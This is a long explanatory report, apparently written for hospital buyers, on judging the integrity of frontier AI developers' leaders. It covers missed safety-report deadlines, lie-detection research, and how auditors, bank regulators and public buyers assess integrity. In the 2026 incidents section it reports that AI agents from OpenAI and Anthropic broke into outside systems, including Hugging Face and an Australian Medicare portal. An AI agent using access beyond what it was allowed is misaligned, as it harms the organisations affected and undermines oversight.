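A promise to publish by a certain date is easier to check than a pledge to pause. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the large developers, including xAI, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but it applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would have a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline in May and published the revised framework in August. Missing the May deadline was a clear breach, because xAI chose the date itself.

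xAI also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and published the accompanying safety information about six weeks later. Customers who started using the model on the first day had to do so without it.

Google's case is less clear. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document, called a model card, on 16 April. British politicians later accused it of breaking its international commitments. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it was honouring its commitments. The card was three weeks late if "release" means the day people could start using the model, but early if it means the day Google stopped calling the model experimental.

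OpenAI had a similar dispute in the same month. It released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one. Each company gave a reason that depended on a key word, and each had decided for itself what that word meant. This is a mild warning to customers about the next promise that depends on an undefined word, and a reason to ask for a definition.

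The institute criticized Meta's safety framework for, among other things, not disclosing its thresholds. Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed one or whether Meta then did what it had promised.

California now requires large developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model, so a late report may also break state law. The release and report dates will still be useful to customers, who can compare them without waiting for the attorney general to act.

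### Who spoke first in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested leaders' openness in a way a publication schedule can't, because disclosing them was embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits. To compare companies, a customer needs four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company found out, when it told the people affected, and when the public heard. The delay between finding out and telling the people affected reveals the most about leaders' openness. A long delay before the company found out may mean only that nobody was watching closely enough.

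OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. The disclosure was quick, but Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, so keeping quiet would have been risky as well as wrong.

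The breach of an Australian government website is more informative, because the government hadn't noticed it. One of OpenAI's agents got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on official documents, together give this sequence:

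- On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent got into the portal.
- By 12 August, people inside OpenAI had noted the breach. The company was reviewing its agents' earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack.
- On 10 September, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there read it the next day.
- On 15 September, Services Australia told the country's cyber-intelligence agency.
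- On 22 September, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details.
- On 24 September, Australians heard about the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

OpenAI therefore took 84 days to tell the government. It apparently didn't know for the first 55 days, which is a failure of monitoring. The other 29 days bear on integrity, because somebody at the company knew by then.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. The explanation is believable, since investigators often dislike reporting facts they only half understand. But early notice of a breach lets a government search its own systems while the records are fresh. A hospital would also want a call on the first day, even if the caller could tell it very little.

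Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models accessed patient records.

Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. This would count against Altman if he knew about the breach when they met, but nothing public seems to show whether he did.

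A public inbox was an odd place to send a message about a breach of a government server, but OpenAI did tell Australia something that Australia might never have discovered. A customer should give it some credit for that, though less than if it had done so in August, because by September California was investigating the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's executives had reason to expect that other incidents would come out.

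Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest of which dated back about three months, to April. In this case the company disclosed the break-ins before the press did; Anadolu Agency and other news organisations reported them the next day. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. By then every developer had a reason to review its old tests, and OpenAI's admission had made another one less shocking. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

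These dates do not show a perfect record for either company. Both disclosed incidents that outsiders had not publicly connected to them, but they did so during a summer when the whole industry was under unusual scrutiny, so a customer could learn more from how they behave in a quiet year.

The best-documented cases of agents entering outside systems in 2026 come from these two companies, but that doesn't show that Google or Meta is doing better. A company with no published incidents may have safer agents, but it may also monitor them less closely or have kept incidents private. A hospital could ask Google and Meta whether they have searched their past tests for unauthorised access, when they searched and what they found, and it could record any refusal to answer.

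### What the record leaves out

Promise-tracking favours companies that promise little. Suppose one developer makes twenty specific promises and breaks two, while another promises only to be responsible. The first has kept 90% of its promises and the second has broken none, but the hospital knows far more about what to expect from the first. Similarly, xAI can't be marked down for breaking the White House commitments, because it never made them. It's better to first count the specific promises on subjects the hospital cares about, and then look at the share kept.

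Counting broken promises can also discourage companies from making promises at all. If journalists punish a developer more for missing its own target than for never having one, its lawyers will advise it to stop publishing targets. Customers can counter this by treating an honest explanation of a missed target as better than silence.

A company's record also reflects the actions of many people. Sutskever and Leike promised that their team would have 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but other people decided who got the chips. Whoever wrote to Services Australia may have been pressing colleagues for weeks to let the email go out. Before the hospital holds a broken promise against a chief executive, it needs to know whether he made the promise, could have kept it, and knew that the company was breaking it. Those facts seldom come out without a court case or a leak. A long pattern of broken promises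 is somewhat stronger evidence about a leader, because one who stays in charge through repeated breaches has at least tolerated them.

Customers can track only the promises they can check, which is perhaps the most awkward gap in the record. An executive who cares only about reputation would still publish safety reports on time, because journalists check the dates. The same executive might not delete a hospital's patient notes as promised, because nobody outside would notice. A good public record shows that a company keeps its word when people are watching, and the hospital has to decide how far to trust the company to delete the notes when nobody is.

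## Experiments and statistical studies on judging honesty from outside

Hospital managers who can't check whether a developer has deleted their patient notes may try to judge the developer's leaders instead. They could ask to meet the chief executive, watch his interviews or look into his past. Psychologists have tested how well people spot lies by watching and listening. Researchers in accounting and finance have searched the records of thousands of companies for signs that an executive is dishonest.

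### Spotting lies in person

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers make short statements, usually half of them lies, and strangers judge which are true. A judge who guesses will get about 50% right. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 published and unpublished papers with 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. The judges correctly classified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing people.

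Conditions make a small difference to how accurately people judge honesty. Judges who watched a video without sound did barely better than guessing, while those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could watch and listen. A manager therefore loses little by reading an executive's interview instead of watching it. Judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who hadn't. Lies were harder to spot when the speaker had time to prepare, as a chief executive usually does.

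Speakers who had a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying. An honest executive who is anxious about a data leak could easily make a worse impression than a calm, dishonest one.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 direct comparisons between ordinary people and professionals such as police officers, judges, job interviewers and auditors, and the professionals did no better. Confidence is no guide to accuracy either. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, pooled 18 groups of people who had judged whether others were lying. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

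Bond and DePaulo later looked for the few people who might be unusually good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score they would have expected if everyone had been guessing.

People could do badly at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations and concluded that the lack of good signs matters more. They also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, an impression that somebody who persuades investors for a living is unlikely to give.

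Critics object that volunteers in a laboratory often tell trivial lies. Bond and DePaulo replied that judges' accuracy was also within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies. They were more sympathetic to the objection that experiments force judges to decide on the spot. When people outside the laboratory describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They usually say they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else.

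Real conversations also presumably contain far fewer lies than experiments do. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined Bond and DePaulo's data in light of the experiments' even split between lies and truths. If only 100 of every 1,000 statements were lies, a judge performing at the average rates would catch 47 of them but also call 351 true statements lies, so nearly nine in ten of her accusations would be wrong.

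### Listening to earnings calls

Software can compare far more statements than a person can. For *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), Larcker and Zakolyukina collected 29,663 transcripts of calls held between September 2003 and May 2007, in which executives of American companies discussed quarterly results with outsiders. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to the accounts discussed on it. They used four definitions of "serious", the strictest of which counted only corrections where the Securities and Exchange Commission had alleged fraud or a material misstatement. Only 274 (1.6%) of the 17,150 calls with usable remarks by a chief executive met the strictest definition.

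Their software estimated how likely each call was to be deceptive by counting different kinds of words. They tested it on calls they had not used to build it. Given one deceptive and one truthful call by a chief executive, it ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious 57% to 63% of the time, depending on how deception was defined. For chief financial officers the range was 58% to 67%. Guessing would give 50%. The software did at least as well as several methods based on the companies' accounts.

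Deceptive executives used phrases such as "you know" more often and referred to shareholder value less often. Deceptive chief executives also used extremely positive words, such as "fantastic", more often and anxious words less often. An executive who knew about these findings could quickly change most of these habits.

The software was much less useful for deciding whom to accuse. Under the strictest definition, flagging the most suspicious 30% of chief executives' calls would catch 44% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flag 30% of the truthful ones. Of the roughly 5,100 flagged calls, about 120 were deceptive. Larcker and Zakolyukina also had to assume that the executives knew the accounts were wrong, though some may not have known.

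Language models can use context, which word counts ignore. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained one on true and false written statements. It classified new statements correctly about 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell to roughly chance on a type of statement that wasn't in its training data. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, had language models judge whether people were lying, in experiments much like the older ones with human judges. In some of their tests the models labelled most statements as lies, so they caught about 86% of lies but recognised only about 20% of true statements.

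Both teams used models weaker than those of late 2026, and newer models may do better. But before a customer relied on one, somebody would need to test it on executives and compare its answers with what investigators later established.

### Letters that explain too much

Dikolli, Keusch and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavioral Integrity, Auditor Responses, and Firm Outcomes*, looked for signs of behavioural integrity in what chief executives write. They define it as the match that other people see between someone's words and deeds. They reasoned that chief executives who often fail to do what they said will need to explain more.

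The researchers therefore built a dictionary of words that signal explanations and, in the paper's 2018 version, applied it to more than 30,000 annual letters to shareholders. Some companies have more to explain than others, so they counted only explanations beyond the number that the company's circumstances and the chief executive's other known traits would predict.

Companies whose chief executives explained too much paid higher audit fees and performed worse in the long run, according to Darden School of Business' *Low Integrity CEOs Cost Firms Money* (2019). The fees offer some independent support for this measure of integrity, because auditors meet executives and see documents that outsiders don't. Dikolli suggested that auditors could look for the same habit in those documents, Darden reports.

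Still, a company with a messy business may need both longer explanations and a longer audit, and no statistical adjustment is certain to separate the two. The measure would also miss an executive who breaks promises and never mentions them again.

### What executives do outside work

Other researchers have examined executives' private lives rather than their words. In *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) found that chief executives and chief financial officers with a record of legal infractions were more likely to commit fraud. Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reported that the probability of fraud was about 120% higher under chief executives with a legal record.

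Executives who owned luxury goods were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but chief executives who owned them ran companies with a looser control environment. Auditors use this term for the standards, habits and supervision at the top of an organisation on which its other controls depend. Companies with frugal chief executives also made fewer unintentional errors in their accounts. Owning luxury goods therefore seems to be a better sign of carelessness than of dishonesty.

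Scandals may also be a sign of dishonesty. *CEOs Behaving Badly*, a magazine article about research by Brandon Cline and colleagues, reports that companies whose executives had committed personal indiscretions were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and fraud indictments, and to manipulate their earnings. Some of this could be because a scandal gives lawyers and journalists a reason to look more closely at the company.

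According to the American Accounting Association, auditors respond to allegations of executive misconduct by raising their fees and sometimes by resigning, and they react more strongly to alleged dishonesty or sexual misconduct than to alleged substance abuse or violence. This seems reasonable, since auditors depend on what executives tell them.

### Advertised values and employees' opinions

A company's stated values are easier to find than its chief executive's legal record, but a customer can learn very little from them. In *The value of corporate culture* (2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found that the values companies proclaim appear irrelevant to their performance. They noted in an early version of the paper that 85% of S&P 500 companies had a section on corporate values on their websites, so advertising values doesn't help customers choose between most of them.

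Employees' opinions were more informative. The researchers used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which questions employees at more than 1,000 American companies (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Companies whose employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical performed better.

The study doesn't prove that honest managers make companies successful. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, pointed out that it compares different companies rather than following each one over time, so success might instead improve employees' opinion of their managers. The researchers tried to adjust for that. Their result also concerns company performance rather than honesty with customers, and employees who trust their managers may not know what those managers tell customers.

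Other research comes closer to measuring honesty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) describes a study of listed companies that used employees' ratings on Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers. Companies with poor ratings had a higher risk of inaccurate accounts. A hospital can read such reviews for free, though employees who own a lot of stock may rate their company generously.

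Guiso and colleagues also found that listed companies were less able to sustain integrity as a value, and that the usual measures of good corporate governance seemed to make little difference. This gives some reason to doubt that a well-designed board will keep a newly listed developer honest.

### How far one sign should change a customer's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare different kinds of evidence. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 chief executives are seriously dishonest. Nobody has measured the real share, though 10% happens to match the estimate for securities fraud at large listed companies.

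If 100 of 1,000 chief executives are dishonest, and an interviewer notices an evasive manner in 60% of the dishonest ones and 40% of the honest ones, she will notice it in 60 dishonest people and 360 honest ones. Noticing it in a chief executive therefore raises the chance that he is dishonest from 10% to about 14% (60 out of 420).

Suppose she searches for a documented false statement instead. She might find a letter in which the company told customers it had run a safety test, along with internal records showing that it hadn't. She finds such a statement for 50% of the dishonest chief executives and 2% of the honest ones, which makes 50 dishonest people and 18 honest ones. If she finds one for a chief executive, the chance that he or she is dishonest is about 74%, or 50 out of 68.

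Bayes' rule gives the same results in one step:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of dishonest people with the sign ÷ share of honest people with it)

The odds that an executive is dishonest start at 1 to 9. An evasive manner multiplies those odds by 1.5, and a documented false statement multiplies them by 25. Among dishonest executives, an evasive manner is more common than a documented false statement, but it is much weaker evidence because so many honest executives are evasive too.

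An interviewer would need about eight independent signs of dishonesty, each as strong as an evasive manner, to have as much evidence as one documented false statement provides. Signs in an interview are rarely independent. For example, tiredness alone may make an executive hesitate, look away and answer vaguely.

Published research suggests that an evasive manner with these rates would be a fairly good sign of dishonesty compared with other signs. The table applies the formula to the invented rates and to two sets of real ones, starting from 10% each time. The comparison is rough because the real rates describe single statements and calls, not a leader's general honesty.

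| Sign | Dishonest cases with the sign | Honest cases with the sign | Chance of dishonesty after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge thinks the speaker is lying (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 12% |
| Software flags an earnings call (Larcker and Zakolyukina) | 44% | 30% | 14% |
| Evasive manner (invented) | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Documented false statement (invented) | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The 74% depends heavily on how rarely honest executives make false statements that somebody can document. They sometimes do so because they misunderstand a colleague or sign a page a lawyer wrote. If the interviewer found such a statement for 10% of honest executives instead of 2%, the chance of dishonesty would rise only to about 36%. This could easily happen at a company whose internal messages have come out in court, since there is more to search.

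A false statement is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty only when something also shows that the leader knew the truth. For example, Altman's reported statement to Murati about the safety review counts strongly against his honesty only if he knew it was wrong.

If the interviewer searches and finds nothing, the chance of dishonesty falls to about 5%, because 50 of the remaining 932 executives are dishonest. It would fall by less if she could search only what the company had chosen to publish.

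### From groups to one person

A real difference between two groups can be almost useless to a customer judging any one member of either. Suppose that 2% of chief executives with a clean record commit fraud. If fraud is 120% more likely among those with a legal record, about 4.4% of them commit it. A hospital that refused to deal with anyone who had a record would be rejecting someone who had committed no fraud more than 95% of the time.

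A difference like this is more useful to people who deal with many companies. An audit firm with 1,000 clients can spend extra hours on the 100 that look riskiest, and it will probably catch more fraud even though most of those 100 are honest. A hospital choosing among five developers makes only one choice, so its mistakes can't average out.

The studies of executives also mostly concern false financial accounts, and nobody knows whether the leaders who would exaggerate revenue are the same ones who would exaggerate the results of a safety test.

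Meeting a chief executive can still be worthwhile if the hospital's managers use the time to collect answers they can check. They could ask when the developer last kept a customer's data longer than promised and how soon it told the customer, then request the answer in writing. They should ask about things that matter, because Bond and DePaulo suggest that the craftiest liars build a reputation for honesty by telling the truth about trivial things. The managers can ignore how the chief executive looked when he answered, and compare the written reply with what other customers say and any records that come out later.

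## How auditors, bank regulators and public buyers assess integrity

Auditors, bank regulators and government purchasing officers have to decide whether the people who run an organisation are honest enough to deal with. They can't rely on personal impressions, so each profession has written rules about what evidence to collect. In 2026 the US Defense Department decided it couldn't trust a supplier, Anthropic, and two courts examined how it had reached that decision.

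### Financial auditors

Before an audit firm takes on or keeps a company as a client, it must gather enough information about the integrity and ethical values of the company's managers, and sometimes its directors, to justify the decision. This requirement comes from ISQM 1, the international standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their work, which has applied since December 2022. The firm's own financial priorities must not distort the decision. The guidance with the standard suggests asking bankers, lawyers and the previous auditor.

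American rules for listed companies cover the previous auditor in more detail. Under AS 2610, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the new auditor must ask the previous auditor about anything that bears on the managers' integrity, about disagreements over accounting, and about why the company is changing auditors. The previous auditor needs the company's permission to answer fully. If the company refuses, the new auditor must consider what the refusal implies. A hospital could copy this by asking a developer for permission to speak to a former customer.

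The board's long-standing quality-control standard also states that an audit firm does not vouch for a client's integrity by accepting the client. So customers shouldn't treat a well-known auditor as evidence that a developer's leaders have integrity. The board has postponed the standard's replacement, QC 1000, to December 2026.

Once the audit starts, the auditor examines the control environment. Under another international standard, ISA 315, she evaluates whether managers, supervised by the directors, have created a culture of honesty. She might check what happened to the last manager who broke the code of conduct, or whether executives lose their bonuses if profits fall slightly short of a target.

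ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to stay sceptical even if experience has convinced them that the managers are honest. It treats managers' power to override controls as a risk at every company, so auditors must always test accounting entries, look for bias in estimates and ask about the business reasons for unusual transactions. The American standard, AS 2401, is similar. Under a revised ISA 240, which applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, public audit reports on listed companies will include more about fraud.

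British law gives auditors a right to see a company's books and makes it a crime to mislead them knowingly or recklessly. American law also forbids officers and directors of listed companies from misleading auditors. Auditors can't search an office, but they can resign or refuse to approve the accounts, and either would alarm investors.

Judgements of integrity seem to change what auditors do. In an experiment with audit partners, Beaulieu (2001) found that those who thought less of a prospective client's integrity also saw more risk, and recommended collecting more evidence and charging higher fees. Kizirian, Mayhew and Sneathen (2005) studied working papers from real audits and found that when auditors rated managers' integrity lower, they also judged false accounts more likely and sought more persuasive evidence. Neither study can show whether the auditors judged integrity correctly.

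Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron shows how the decision to keep a client can go wrong when the auditor has a large financial interest in keeping it. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to retain Enron. According to an email one of them wrote the next day, they discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and noted that Andersen's fees from the company could reach $100 million a year. They decided that they had the right people and processes to manage the risk. Enron went bankrupt that December.

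### British bank regulators and Jes Staley

In Britain, a bank can't appoint a chief executive until regulators have approved the candidate as "fit and proper". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, share the work. The FCA's handbook lists honesty, integrity and reputation among the most important considerations, along with competence and financial soundness. The regulators look at criminal convictions, court findings, past disciplinary action and whether the candidate has been truthful with regulators before. The bank must also collect references covering the previous six years and recheck its senior managers every year.

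The regulators can demand documents from a bank and question its staff, and giving them false information can be a crime. They can fine managers and ban them from the industry, but must first give them a written warning and a chance to answer. A manager who still disagrees can take the case to an independent tribunal, which hears the evidence afresh.

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had earlier dealt with the financier Jeffrey Epstein as a client at the American bank JPMorgan. After Epstein's arrest and death in the summer of 2019, the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper about the relationship.

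Barclays replied on 8 October 2019 in a letter that Staley had approved but not written. The FCA later called two statements in the letter misleading: that he did not have a close relationship with Epstein, and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays.

The FCA then obtained more than a thousand emails from JPMorgan, in which Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two men had been in touch in October 2015, in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. Staley argued that the relationship had been close professionally but not personally, and that the letter was accurate given what the FCA had asked. The FCA did not accuse him of taking part in Epstein's crimes or knowing about them.

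In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the FCA's ban and cut the fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. It found that both statements were misleading and that Staley had been reckless, because he knew the letter might mislead the regulator and approved it anyway. The tribunal treated this recklessness as a lack of integrity and didn't need to find that he had intended to deceive anyone.

This reasoning is useful to customers because executives seldom write their company's statements. Under the tribunal's approach, a chief executive who approves a false claim that someone else drafted can be responsible for it if he knew enough to see the risk. In an earlier case, in 2018, the regulators fined Staley £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but they treated it as a failure of skill and care rather than integrity, and he kept his job.

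The case also shows that the approval test can miss evidence. The regulators approved Staley in 2015 without seeing the emails, which were on his former employer's computers. He resigned in November 2021, two years after the letter, and the tribunal ruled five years and eight months after it. A hospital choosing an AI assistant can't wait that long, and it couldn't have obtained the emails from JPMorgan.

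### Public buyers

US federal agencies may award contracts only to "responsible" suppliers. Section 113 of title 41 of the US Code defines these as suppliers with, among other things, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. The government has been rewriting its detailed purchasing rules since 2025, but this requirement is in the statute.

The official who awards a contract has to decide whether the bidder meets the standard. She can ask the bidder for information and reject the bid if she doesn't get enough. She also checks a federal database that covers convictions, some civil judgments and penalties, and contracts that agencies ended because the supplier failed to perform. Suppliers can add comments to their own records.

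An agency can also debar a company, excluding it from federal contracts altogether, usually for no more than three years. Grounds include fraud and other conduct that shows a lack of business honesty. The agency may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish it. The company normally gets notice and thirty days to respond.

Article 57 of the European Union's 2014 procurement directive lets public buyers exclude a supplier if they can demonstrate by appropriate means that it committed "grave professional misconduct, which renders its integrity questionable". The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that grave misconduct normally involves wrongful intent or serious negligence, so an ordinary breach of contract isn't automatically enough. The supplier can avoid exclusion by showing that it has paid for the harm, cooperated with investigators and made changes to prevent a repeat.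 Exclusion on this ground lasts at most three years from the event.

A public hospital in the EU can use this rule against an AI developer, but it would need something like a regulator's finding or a court judgment to demonstrate the misconduct. There are few of these because the industry is young.

A clean record can also mislead a public buyer. Leonard Francis, whose company supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports, bribed naval officers with cash, travel and prostitutes. An agent of the Navy's investigative service passed him files on the inquiries into his company. The Navy kept awarding him contracts until his arrest in 2013, and he later pleaded guilty to bribery and fraud. His company's record looked acceptable partly because he was paying some of the people who should have reported on it.

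### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

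That autumn the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might instead use a law on essential supplies to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February.

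The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company and Amodei of "duplicity" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Under Secretary Emil Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. He said the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, had questioned a use of Claude that its contract allowed, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. He later said the claim about an approval role referred to a December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company for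 an exception to its restrictions.

Anthropic replied in court that it couldn't do what Michael feared, because its staff can't see the department's prompts to Claude and can't alter a model or shut it down after the department has installed it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model first. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the use in question, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government didn't rebut the technical evidence, but argued that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future model.

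On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. After the technical argument failed, the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was the department's distrust of the company, which she found rested mainly on that public criticism.

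She also doubted that officials believed their own accusation. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The designation also rested on a second statute, which Anthropic challenged separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. It lost there by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute in the California case covers sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that a supplier can do that without any bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to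 bring Anthropic under the statute.

The majority wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now declare any contractor a risk for openly enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

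The two courts can both be right about their own statutes, but they disagree about why the department acted. Lin thought officials would not have gone so far if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Washington majority found no connection between the company's advocacy and the decision, because the department had done business with Anthropic through years of such advocacy and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin's argument better explains the public insults and the ban on unrelated business, while the majority's better explains why the department acted when it did.

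On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court hadn't decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

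### Integrity or terms of use

Officials described the dispute as a matter of integrity, using the word "duplicity." A supplier that secretly altered a model to frustrate its customer would be dishonest, but Lin found that the government had identified no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with military operations. Anthropic had told the department in advance which uses it would refuse. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, the judges said that this refusal had prompted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

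So this was mainly a dispute about terms of use, though the department had a serious concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it isn't a reason to call the supplier dishonest. A hospital could face a smaller version of the problem if its AI assistant refused to discuss drug overdoses. It should check for this by reading the terms and testing the assistant rather than by studying the chief executive's character.

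The episode is slight evidence in favour of Anthropic's leaders, who kept to a stated position when the company expected the designation to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But in the same month they dropped the company's promise to pause training. The refusal also brought Anthropic a lot of favourable attention, and its valuation reportedly passed $900 billion afterwards, so the net financial cost of the stand is hard to judge.

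The department's process is a better guide to what a fair assessment needs. Hegseth announced the result on 27 February, but Michael's memo is dated 2 March. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials complained to the appeals court about this order. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. It could ask the department to reconsider, but the department refused, according to MLex. The appeals court thought a later hearing was enough in an urgent matter. But Lin found that the department had misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake quickly if the department had shown it the memo first.

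### What an ordinary customer lacks

At their best, auditors, bank regulators and public buyers judge what people have done and written, obtain documents those people might prefer to keep private, and hear their response before deciding.

| | What they judge | How they get documents | When the other side can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Accounts, transactions and managers' past conduct | A legal right to the books in Britain, and the threat of refusing to approve the accounts | Before the auditor signs the report |
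| British bank regulators | Convictions, findings, references and statements to regulators | Legal powers to demand papers and question people | Before a fine or ban, and again at a tribunal |
| Public buyers | Court and agency findings, and performance on past contracts | Bidders must supply them or risk losing the contract | Before debarment in most American cases, and before exclusion in the EU |
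| A private hospital | Whatever is public, plus what the developer agrees to show | By asking, or by bargaining for a right in the contract | Whenever the hospital chooses |

The third column shows the hospital's main disadvantage. It can ask a developer for internal test results, but it has no legal power to obtain them before a lawsuit, and it can't get anything from a former employer or a rival. It could threaten to buy elsewhere, as a government does, but a developer with thousands of customers may not mind losing one hospital. The developer would probably listen to a large group of hospitals that asked together.

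Customers have limited powers to assess the integrity of a frontier developer's leaders, and nobody with stronger powers does it fully for them. No regulator in Britain or the United States has to approve the chief executive of a frontier developer as fit and proper. A listed developer's auditor checks its accounts, not what it tells customers about safety tests or deleted data. Some companies commission security reports and AI management certificates, which cover part of what the audit leaves out.

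The hospital can still use the public records these professions produce. The FCA publishes its findings against managers, much of the American contractor database is public, and court rulings are easy to find. If the hospital's staff find a statement that looks false, they can also send the developer the statement and the document that seems to contradict it, and ask for an explanation. This takes little effort and may show that the staff misread the document.

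## What audits, certificates and contracts can give a customer

A hospital can't demand a developer's internal records, but it can read the work of people who have seen some of them. Accountants check developers' security procedures, certification firms check how they manage AI, and outside researchers have begun to publish reviews of their safety work. These are all forms of assurance, in which an independent party checks evidence and states whether a company's claim is accurate. The value of assurance depends on which claim the reviewer checked, who paid for the review and who saw the full result. A hospital that worries about dishonest leaders also needs to know whether anyone checked the leaders' conduct.

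### SOC 2 reports

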